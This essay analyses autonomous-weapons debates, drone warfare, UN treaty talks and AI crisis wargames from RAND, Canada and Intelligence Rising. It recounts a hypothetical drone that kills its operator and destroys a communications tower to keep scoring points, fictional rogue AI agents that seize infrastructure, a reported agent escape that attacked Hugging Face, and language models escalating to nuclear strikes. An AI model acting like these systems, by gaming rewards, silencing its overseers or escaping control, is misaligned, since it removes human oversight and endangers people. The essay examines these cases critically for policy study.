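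Scharre noted that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blow holes in walls for the small ones, but Scharre replied that people could build defences in layers. Russell had said in the interview, before Scharre's article appeared, that he knew of no effective countermeasures. The Navy's laser could shoot down only one drone at a time, and defensive swarms would have to be in place wherever an attack might come. Chicken wire may well protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but it doesn't protect people walking down a street.

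Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade drones away from terrorists, but that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He therefore expected a treaty to do little about the threat he considered real. Russell answered that a treaty limits quantity. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, but the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large stocks off the market. He added that a group with a few dozen drones does not need autonomy because it can use human pilots. The January reply therefore called Scharre's pessimism about bans inconsistent with the historical record.

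The comparison with chemical weapons only partly supports Russell's argument. Gas is not much use against soldiers with masks, so most armies lost little by giving it up. They would lose much more by giving up cheap, precise drones, so they would have a stronger reason to refuse a treaty or cheat on it.

The fourth assumption depends on who the attackers are. Good swarm software would do much of the coordination that now takes a trained organisation, so terrorists would need less skill. The film never identifies the attackers, so they could also be working for a government, in which case the assumptions about terrorists aren't needed. If the four assumptions are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the version with terrorists has a probability of about 6%, and the version with a government, which needs only mass production and weak defences, has a probability of 25%. These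 numbers are invented, but they show why refuting the terrorist version would not refute the film's general warning.

Scharre (2018) ended the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed largely about how institutions would react. He cited recent attacks with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi tanker. He predicted that such attacks would grow larger and more autonomous, but doubted that they would ever reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He did worry, in a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, about a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it.

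### What drone warfare has shown since

The war in Ukraine has shown that states will build small lethal drones in huge numbers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and was forecast to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025. *Drones* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, estimates that the cost of a precision strike has fallen by a factor of ten to a hundred. But Ukraine built its drones to fight an invading army, so Scharre may still be right that governments won't build them to massacre civilians.

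The price in Slaughterbots was too low. If half a city means 500,000 people and half the drones succeed, which Russell thought would be good enough, the attackers need a million drones. At $25 million in total, each would cost $25. A simple Ukrainian attack drone costs roughly $500, so $25 million would buy 50,000 drones, which would kill 25,000 people at the same success rate. That would still be one of the deadliest attacks on a city since the Second World War. But simple drones need pilots and can't search buildings for particular people. Choussat (2026) reports that drones able to search indoors on their own have existed since 2022 and typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $25,000 each, $25 million would buy 1,000.

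Russell told Crowder that anyone who wanted to use tens of thousands of drones would have to make them autonomous, because there would be too many for people to fly. He was wrong, since Ukraine has used far more than that, mostly with human pilots, by training thousands of crews and spreading the flights over a year. His argument still holds for a sudden attack by a small group, as in *Slaughterbots*, because a few people can't fly 50,000 drones in an afternoon.

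Full autonomy has been slower to arrive than the film suggested. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had not appeared by the end of 2025, and that Ukraine's stated policy keeps people in charge of final decisions. Weber mentions claims of less ambitious systems in an unconfirmed UN report about autonomous drones in Libya in 2020 and in a Ukrainian company's 2023 announcement that its drones were attacking autonomously. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes reports that Israel had used autonomous drones in battle. Reporters and governments use "autonomous" for anything from a drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres to one that chooses its own targets, so they can disagree about whether the film has come true.

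Drones still have difficulty telling friend from foe. Choussat quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that a force that doesn't care about civilians can "simply hit any target that moves". The most impressive ability of the drones in *Slaughterbots* is sparing people who aren't their targets, which attackers who want a massacre don't need. This makes the slow progress of military drones somewhat less reassuring, since armies that try to obey the laws of war have to distinguish targets from civilians and terrorists don't.

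Both men were partly right about defences. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine hang nets over roads and weld cages onto vehicles, more elaborate versions of Scharre's chicken wire. They also jam radio signals, but drone makers then began to guide some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the US Army War College, explains that forces now have to spread out, gather quickly to take an objective and spread out again, but the inhabitants of a city can't live like that.

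Armed groups have used drones more often, as Scharre predicted, and no known attack by such a group has come close to the film's death toll. This is some evidence for his view, but it is limited because the film's makers thought its weapons were several years away, and some of the technology is only now becoming cheap.

One of the film's claims, that so small a charge could kill, did get an official check like the one Vessey gave Reagan. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robots fired a three-gram shaped charge, which concentrates its explosive force in one direction, at a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. The test didn't bear on Scharre's four assumptions, because he had never disputed that the drones would be lethal.

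### The UN talks in 2026

On 21 November 2026 a CCW review conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover such weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

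The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In 2017 Russell put the chance of a ban within a decade below 50% and named Russia as the most likely obstacle. The new timetable makes a CCW ban by the end of 2027 almost impossible.

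No public document shows that *Slaughterbots* changed any government's position. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had begun in 2014, and many developing countries were already calling for a ban at the 2017 meeting where campaigners showed the film. Its two million views may have helped make the subject familiar, but the governments that mattered most had clear military reasons to resist a ban. Reagan could respond to *WarGames* by ordering his own staff to look into computer break-ins, but a ban on autonomous weapons would bind the United States and Russia only if they agreed to it.

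Verification is also an obstacle, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ only in their software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* therefore predicts that autonomous drones will be harder to govern than piloted ones, whose production soared despite years of talks. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* nevertheless describes the talks as useful practice for the cooperation that more powerful AI will require, although governments have so far mostly postponed the decision.

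### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which cost it points, so the drone killed the operator. After trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

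News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. An Air Force spokeswoman denied to the news site Insider that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

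The story was easy to believe because the speaker's job was testing military AI, and he told it as an engineer would describe a real test, in the past tense and with a failed repair in the middle. It also resembled the films that had led Russell's defence official to think of Skynet. Without asking, listeners could not tell that the story was invented.

Hamilton had a reasonable case for calling the outcome plausible. Researchers had recorded many simulated agents that collected points in ways their designers hadn't intended, and an operator who blocks points is an obstacle. But the outcome makes sense only if the drone attacks unless someone tells it to stop, so that silencing the operator lets it collect more points. If it needs permission for each attack, killing the operator or destroying the tower gains it nothing, because it can no longer get permission. In Hamilton's account, the operator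 both approves and forbids attacks, so it isn't clear which kind of drone he had in mind.

Even under the rule that rewards silencing the operator, a drone that learns by trial and error would learn to attack the operator only if it did so at some point and its score improved. The designers would have to put an operator in the simulated world, make that operator possible to kill, and let the drone fire at things other than missile sites. A simulation built that way might well produce Hamilton's result, but it would be evidence only about that training method and that set of rules. Engineers would still have to show that a real drone shared them. Even without an experiment, a designer who read the story carefully could decide to make the drone hold fire when it loses contact.

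## RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND, whose researchers had twice reviewed the Pentagon's planning scenarios, also runs exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It gathers officials and analysts in a room, tells them that a crisis has begun, and asks what they would advise the president to do. The crises are openly fictional, unlike Tucker Hamilton's story about AI, which his listeners took for a test result. The first report on the exercises came out in October 2025. Soon afterward, Girven, who works on them, wrote that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the exercises, now says it has done hundreds of runs.

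### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND calls its format "The Day After". Its researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they ran the information warfare exercise six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent their assigned department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the job. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat an exercise with many different groups.

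In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what it means and what to recommend. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and at the end the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their earlier advice. The designers write both turns in advance, so nothing the players recommend in the first can prevent what happens in the second, and no umpire has to decide whether a response would have worked. This makes the format a tabletop exercise, although RAND also calls it a game.

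The designers usually set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise hardly changed. Officials can then draw on what they know about real agencies. But the assumption favours the attacker, because AI agents able to seize factories around the world would probably come from an industry whose ordinary products had also improved, and defenders would be using those products.

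### The standard for including a crisis

RAND describes its scenarios as plausible, but its main test is whether the technology is credible. Smith and colleagues call the potential for AGI "technically credible but uncertain". RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* accepts that nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work, and argues that assuming it won't arrive would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" if it did.

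That is a good reason to study AGI, but it is little evidence for any particular story. Even someone certain that AGI is coming could doubt that it would escape human control, or that it would attack power stations if it did.

At RAND, Smith and colleagues include loss of control because people often describe it as a potentially very large risk, though they admit that it is unclear how it might happen. This is a tail-risk argument without a probability, so it would justify including any disaster that enough people describe as enormous.

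How much this matters depends on what the argument is used to justify. The four runs of Robot Insurgency took about 100 hours of players' time, and even a very small chance of a catastrophe makes that worthwhile, whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. A government deciding whether to spend billions on the players' suggestions would need a better estimate, which the exercise can't provide.

Another reason RAND starts with a crisis is that its researchers think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for Washington to deal with mainly by making policy in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to particular incidents. If so, officials should at least decide beforehand what they would need.

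### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks abroad. Nobody knows who is responsible.

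A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking control of factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate.

The groups that played it were quite different from one another:

| Run | Current or former top officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
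|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The analysts came from RAND and other research organisations. Smith and colleagues stress the experience of the government players, who included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. But only 17 of the 50 players are listed as current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. The third run had nine junior analysts and nobody who had held a top job.

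RAND also invited people who were likely to take the subject seriously. It started with officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's specialists. These may well be the officials who would handle a real AI crisis, but they are a poor sample for estimating how many officials would think the scenario absurd.

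### What the players wanted

In all four runs, players argued about who had launched the attack, because most of their response depended on the answer. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

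Players therefore wanted ways to trace an AI attack quickly and tell whether it was deliberate. They also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Shutting down connected machines was harder than players had hoped. In every run, players doubted that the government could order a wide shutdown, or even knew which machines were most at risk. Many of the machines belong to private companies, and some come from abroad. Some players proposed building physical off switches into the machines, since an intruder might disable a software switch. When two of the groups discussed how the government might have introduced such switches beforehand, they raised concerns about security and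 civil rights.

Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted an analysis of the AI's motives and some idea of how to talk to it. Every group also wanted to cooperate with China, preferably through an existing private channel. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might have trouble contacting anybody.

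Some of these requests make sense even without a rogue AI. Faster attribution and backup systems for finance, food and health care would also help against a hostile state or a criminal gang, so someone who finds the second turn far-fetched can still support them. Rules of engagement for fighting an AI, or a study of its psychology, are worth funding only if something like the second turn could happen.

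### What the script settled in advance

The players emphasized attribution partly because the designers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn and revealed it in the second, much as the designers of Dark Winter scripted a vaccine shortage for players to discover. How the players said they would respond to each suspect is more informative, because those answers came from their own experience. The answers suggest that a mistaken attribution could be more dangerous than the original attack.

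The starting point also shaped the answers. Britain's Cygnus exercise began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus. Robot Insurgency begins after AI agents have got loose, so most of the players' requests concerned the response. RAND sometimes adds a stage in which players consider how officials could have prevented the crisis. But with two hours and a dozen players, each person has about ten minutes to speak, minus the time spent on briefings.

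RAND also leaves out how the agents escaped and what they need to keep running. Neill and colleagues wanted no leaps of faith between the steps of a defence scenario, so they would object. The omission matters when players discuss a counterattack, though not when they discuss backup power. If the agents can run only on large clusters of specialised chips, officials could find the data centres that house them and cut the power. If copies can run on ordinary computers, that would achieve little, and officials would need a way to clean millions of machines. The players couldn't tell which tool they needed because the designers hadn't decided what the agents could run on.

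Many players concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The designers chose how far it had spread, so this is a conclusion about their script. With fewer infected systems, players might have found that some responses worked better than others.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a tool that quickly identifies the attacker. This would improve the exercise because RAND could compare groups with and without the tool to see whether it changed their decisions, although the comparison still couldn't show that anyone can build such a tool.

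### The rogue agents of July 2026

RAND set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack occurred then. This doesn't count against the exercise, because RAND wasn't making a forecast. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so one step of the scenario has now happened on a small scale.

To take invented numbers, suppose that in spring 2025 an analyst had put the chance of AI agents escaping and attacking another organisation within two years at 20%, and the chance of such an escape growing into a worldwide crisis at 1%. The combined chance would have been 0.2%, rising to 1% once an escape had happened. The incident can therefore make the scenario much more credible while leaving it improbable. It should also affect the estimated chance of an escape becoming a worldwide crisis. OpenAI's slowness to notice the escape is a reason to raise that estimate, and Hugging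 Face's success in containing it is a reason to lower it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial companies signed an open letter that August urging leaders to make defence against AI-enabled hacking an immediate priority and to fix existing weaknesses. RAND's players wanted to do something similar regardless of who the attacker was. The letter followed several real breaches, so the companies already had reason to call for these measures without an exercise.

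### The other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the first scenario RAND reported on, which involves no attack. Players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company reports passing a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks for government support.

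Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They debated whether to help American companies with money, looser energy regulation, or access to sensitive and even classified data. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

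All the players had the same briefing, so the briefing can't explain why some favoured a race and others a deal. The exercise was useful because it showed that they disagreed about how much a country would gain by winning the race.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario about the misuse of AI to design viruses, which RAND ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the threat altogether. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

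Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Health officials would want this for natural pandemics too, so the case for it holds whether or not AI can design a virus. The dispute over restricting models depends on that question, and laboratory evidence would do more to settle it than ten more runs of the exercise.

Girven listed another scenario, Cyber Surprise, among those whose reports were still to come. RAND has also changed the players' roles. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes exercises in which players acted as leaders of companies and civil society groups dealing with problems caused by AI. This fills a gap noticed by the Robot Insurgency players, who all represented the government but thought that much of the expertise on AI, and much of the information about affected networks, was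 in private hands.

Three European exercises used a scenario closer to recorded events. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download it.

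The officials argued about whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model's risks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Robot Insurgency does not raise this problem, because its AI agents have no known owner whom a minister might want to protect.

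The FlowGPT story has a short and familiar chain of causes. Criminals already use AI for hacking, and developers already release models that anyone can download. The story therefore passes a stricter test than technical credibility, but it can't prepare officials for an AI that nobody is directing.

### Whether the exercises changed anything

Dedicated notetakers recorded what players asked for and needs that the discussion seemed to imply. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes, and Smith and colleagues base their findings on them. Identifying an implied need depends partly on the analyst's judgement, and RAND employees had designed the exercise and were among its players.

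Smith and colleagues report no survey of how likely players thought the scenario was, before or after playing. The facilitator's closing question is only about their advice. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an official who asked for a way to counterattack a rogue AI thought the danger was real or was just playing along. This makes the requests weaker evidence of what officials would fund.

RAND was in a good position to measure whether its exercises changed players' views. The 1,400 hours of play that Girven reports amount to about 700 places in two-hour sessions. RAND could have asked half of the players before the exercise, and the other half afterwards, whether they thought a loss of control could happen within ten years. If the share who agreed had risen from 20% to 30%, a sample that large would very probably have shown it. A sample of 50, as in Robot Insurgency, could easily have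 missed it.

A rise in belief would also need careful interpretation, because Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a detailed story can make an event seem likelier without adding any evidence for it. RAND would need to ask players for their reasons and question them again some months later. Their reasons would help separate players who had learned something true, such as that the government can't shut down infected machines, from players who now thought a robot uprising likely because it had felt vivid.

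Smith and colleagues name no government plan, budget or order that resulted from Robot Insurgency, and their next steps are more exercises and analysis. Nobody has publicly traced a government decision to the series. Officials may have taken ideas back to their agencies, but RAND would have to follow up with them to find out.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a similar event, a one-day workshop in Ottawa, with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain their choice of futures in more detail than Smith and colleagues explain theirs.

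The researchers combined five possible rates of AI progress by 2030 with two levels of human control and three levels of competition among developers, then selected five of the 30 combinations. AI progress stalls in one, and AI stays just short of AGI in another. The other three involve superintelligence, controlled by rival developers in one, by a single developer in another, and by nobody in the third.

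Likelihood was not Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main criterion for choosing futures. They favoured extreme ones because governments neglect them, and they included a stall to mark the lower limit, though they called it highly unrealistic. They also thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, especially one that arrived soon, but included two futures in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. A future that people are planning around is worth examining, even for someone who doesn't expect it to happen.

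They defend preparing for the fastest futures with a number. Even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, they argue, governments would be irresponsible to have no plans. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, a thousand times the minimum in Britain's 2019 guide to its risk assessment. (The public British register has no entry for a loss of control over AI.)

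The argument works well for inexpensive precautions, such as a system for reporting AI incidents. It is less decisive for the most ambitious proposal, an international ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is known to be safe. That could delay the medical and economic benefits that Cass-Beggs and da Mota also expect, which a government would have to weigh too. The 5% also covers good outcomes, so readers who think people could probably control such systems would need a lower figure for the danger.

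Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which suit only one or two. They want governments to start on both kinds at once. But some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for all of them but can't carry them all out. If AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend removing regulations that slow its adoption, while if it stops just short of AGI, they recommend international limits on adoption where needed.

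The workshop groups reached some conclusions that RAND's players did not. The group that discussed an uncontrollable superintelligence also considered electromagnetic pulse weapons, but concluded that such measures would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. Its most important strategy was to prevent the situation through international agreements. RAND's players had to respond to an AI that was already loose, so prevention was no longer an option.

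Participants' political views also affected the results. The group that imagined a superintelligence under American control debated its possible benefits and thought the main risk was a nuclear first strike by a rival. The group that imagined the same technology under Chinese control found no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The assumptions about the technology were the same, so the difference came mostly from how the Canadian participants saw the two governments.

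Several participants said it was the first time that people with such different backgrounds had discussed these questions together. They proposed a government office for advanced AI and international monitoring of what AI systems can do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't credit the workshop with any decision, but because the Privy Council Office was involved, officials at the centre of government heard the discussion, which is a more direct route to influence than a published report.

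### The companies' own exercises

AI companies run exercises too, but they worry about different things. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be AI agents escaping an internal test or somebody misusing a model already on the market.

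An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not describe any individual exercise, so it isn't clear how closely they resembled a wargame in which people play Congress or the public against the company.

The disaster resembles the first turn of Robot Insurgency, but the companies are concerned with what Congress and the public will do to them afterwards. According to Curi, the planning consists mainly of a race to educate members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, and want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. RAND also expects AI policy to develop through crises, but the companies would be subject to the resulting laws, so they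 have a reason to prepare remedies that suit them. The Pentagon's services had a similar reason to write their favourite forces into the common scenarios.

The companies could make these exercises more useful because their engineers know things RAND's players didn't, including how their agents run, how quickly they could shut them down and what an investigator could learn from their logs. If the companies shared the technical findings with the government, officials could replace some of the guesses in Robot Insurgency with facts. The companies might reasonably keep a few details secret to avoid helping attackers.

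The planners also made assumptions that can be checked against later events. They assumed that Democrats would come out of the November elections stronger and move quickly to shut AI down, but would run into obstacles such as an economy that now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027 at the latest.

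## Intelligence Rising and games run with language models

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, players can try almost anything, from bribing a rival's engineers to nationalising Tencent. Each turn, a facilitator decides whether their ideas would work and what happens next. The story therefore depends on the facilitator's sense of what is plausible as well as on the players' choices. RAND's facilitators never have to judge whether a player's idea would work. Researchers have also begun to use language models as umpires, and the models can play through a short exercise in under a minute.

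### From role-play to rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) dates the development of Intelligence Rising itself to 2018. The game had no fixed rules until September 2019, when a larger group spent five days in Oxford turning it into a tabletop game. The designers simplified it and moved it online during the pandemic.

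Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Teams choose their moves without seeing one another's, and the facilitator then resolves them all together. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to neglect some problems. It describes these actions in its own words. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. Teams can keep their moves secret.

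The top of the technology tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, new products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which players can try to reduce. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Each team also has its own victory conditions, but in some outcomes every team loses.

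The facilitator uses the scores and dice to decide whether an action succeeds. If the American government team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra check for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can ask each one privately whether it will comply, and tells them how easy cheating would be based on the effort that went into verification. When a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. The dice prevent the facilitator from choosing an ending, but the facilitator still strongly influences the odds. The game's three main facilitators handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI slightly differently.

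### What the facilitators saw

The facilitators' study first circulated in 2024 and appeared in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. It covers 43 games that the facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They asked themselves what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Each facilitator listed answers separately, and then they grouped the answers in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games.

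Spying was common in the Intelligence Rising games. Governments and companies stole research, often in secret, and a theft in the last turn could change the outcome of the race. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Companies stressed the importance of safety but cut corners as they neared the goal. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and a "global stability" score that began at 7 out of 10 typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

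Players who were behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually cheated. The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between states. Pausing before the most advanced systems often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

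### How much the rules explain

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. This result shows how rarely players acted early enough to prevent that outcome, but the designers had assumed that it would happen otherwise. They also found that full nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West, though their own rulings made American players pass extra checks to attempt it.

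The safety dice have a similar effect. When several teams deploy transformative AI on the last turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the story ends well 70% of the time with one deployment and 49% of the time with two, whatever the players intended. This could be a sensible model of the danger, but a player who sees two-way races end badly is seeing a consequence of the rule.

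"Usually at least one defection" from a treaty is compatible with most signatories keeping their word. If four teams sign and each has an independent 20% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 59% of games. The game also ends soon after the cheating, so teams have much less reason to protect their reputations by being honest. Real governments expect to deal with each other again, unless they think transformative AI will settle matters permanently.

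The patterns that the rules left open are more informative. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of these players knew a good deal about AI risk and would presumably have said beforehand that delay was wise. Some may just have wanted to see the ending, but the result suggests that concern about safety does little to slow a team once a rival is close. The Chinese government and company teams also tended to plan together at one table without being told to. This is better evidence of how the players, mostly Europeans and Americans, imagine China than of how China behaves.

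The players were a selected group. The five conference games were held at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. Most other groups came through word of mouth, and nearly half of all the games were in Britain. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study. They filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they regularly compared notes, so their recollections were not independent. They acknowledge all of this, and would like other teams to build and run similar games so that the results can be compared.

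Forty-three games therefore provide much less evidence than 43 independent observations would. A useful experiment would change one ruling, such as how hard it is to nationalise an American company, and see which patterns remain. The study left out games played after a "policy tree" of options for governing AI was added in 2023.

In 2019 Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to surprise players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when advanced AI arrived. The faster schedule proved more accurate than their estimates. They were less accurate about which companies would matter, building the game around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treating start-ups as occasional shocks. Start-ups went on to make many of the leading products.

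### Whether players acted differently afterwards

The facilitators believe that players left with more humility about planning, more respect for cybersecurity and a stronger sense that AI could transform society. They describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games, and say that a separate study with surveys and interviews is under way. They name no company or government that changed a policy. The groups that played included four from AI companies, two from insurers and seven from think tanks or other non-profits. None is listed as a government group, although three are recorded only as "other", so any influence the game had on official decisions seems to have been indirect.

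The best-documented change is in the facilitators' views. They grew more worried that a race could cause a war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe. These views may be right, but the facilitators had watched dozens of races run under their own rules and rulings, so the experience could have strengthened assumptions they had built into the game.

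### Language models as players and umpires

A game in which models play every role is not a wargame by the usual definition, because no people make the decisions, though many researchers call it one. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that doing so is a "category error", since wargaming is a way of studying how people think.

In early 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models lead invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A separate model then described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long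 out of date, but the study was an early case of one model deciding the outcomes of other models' actions.

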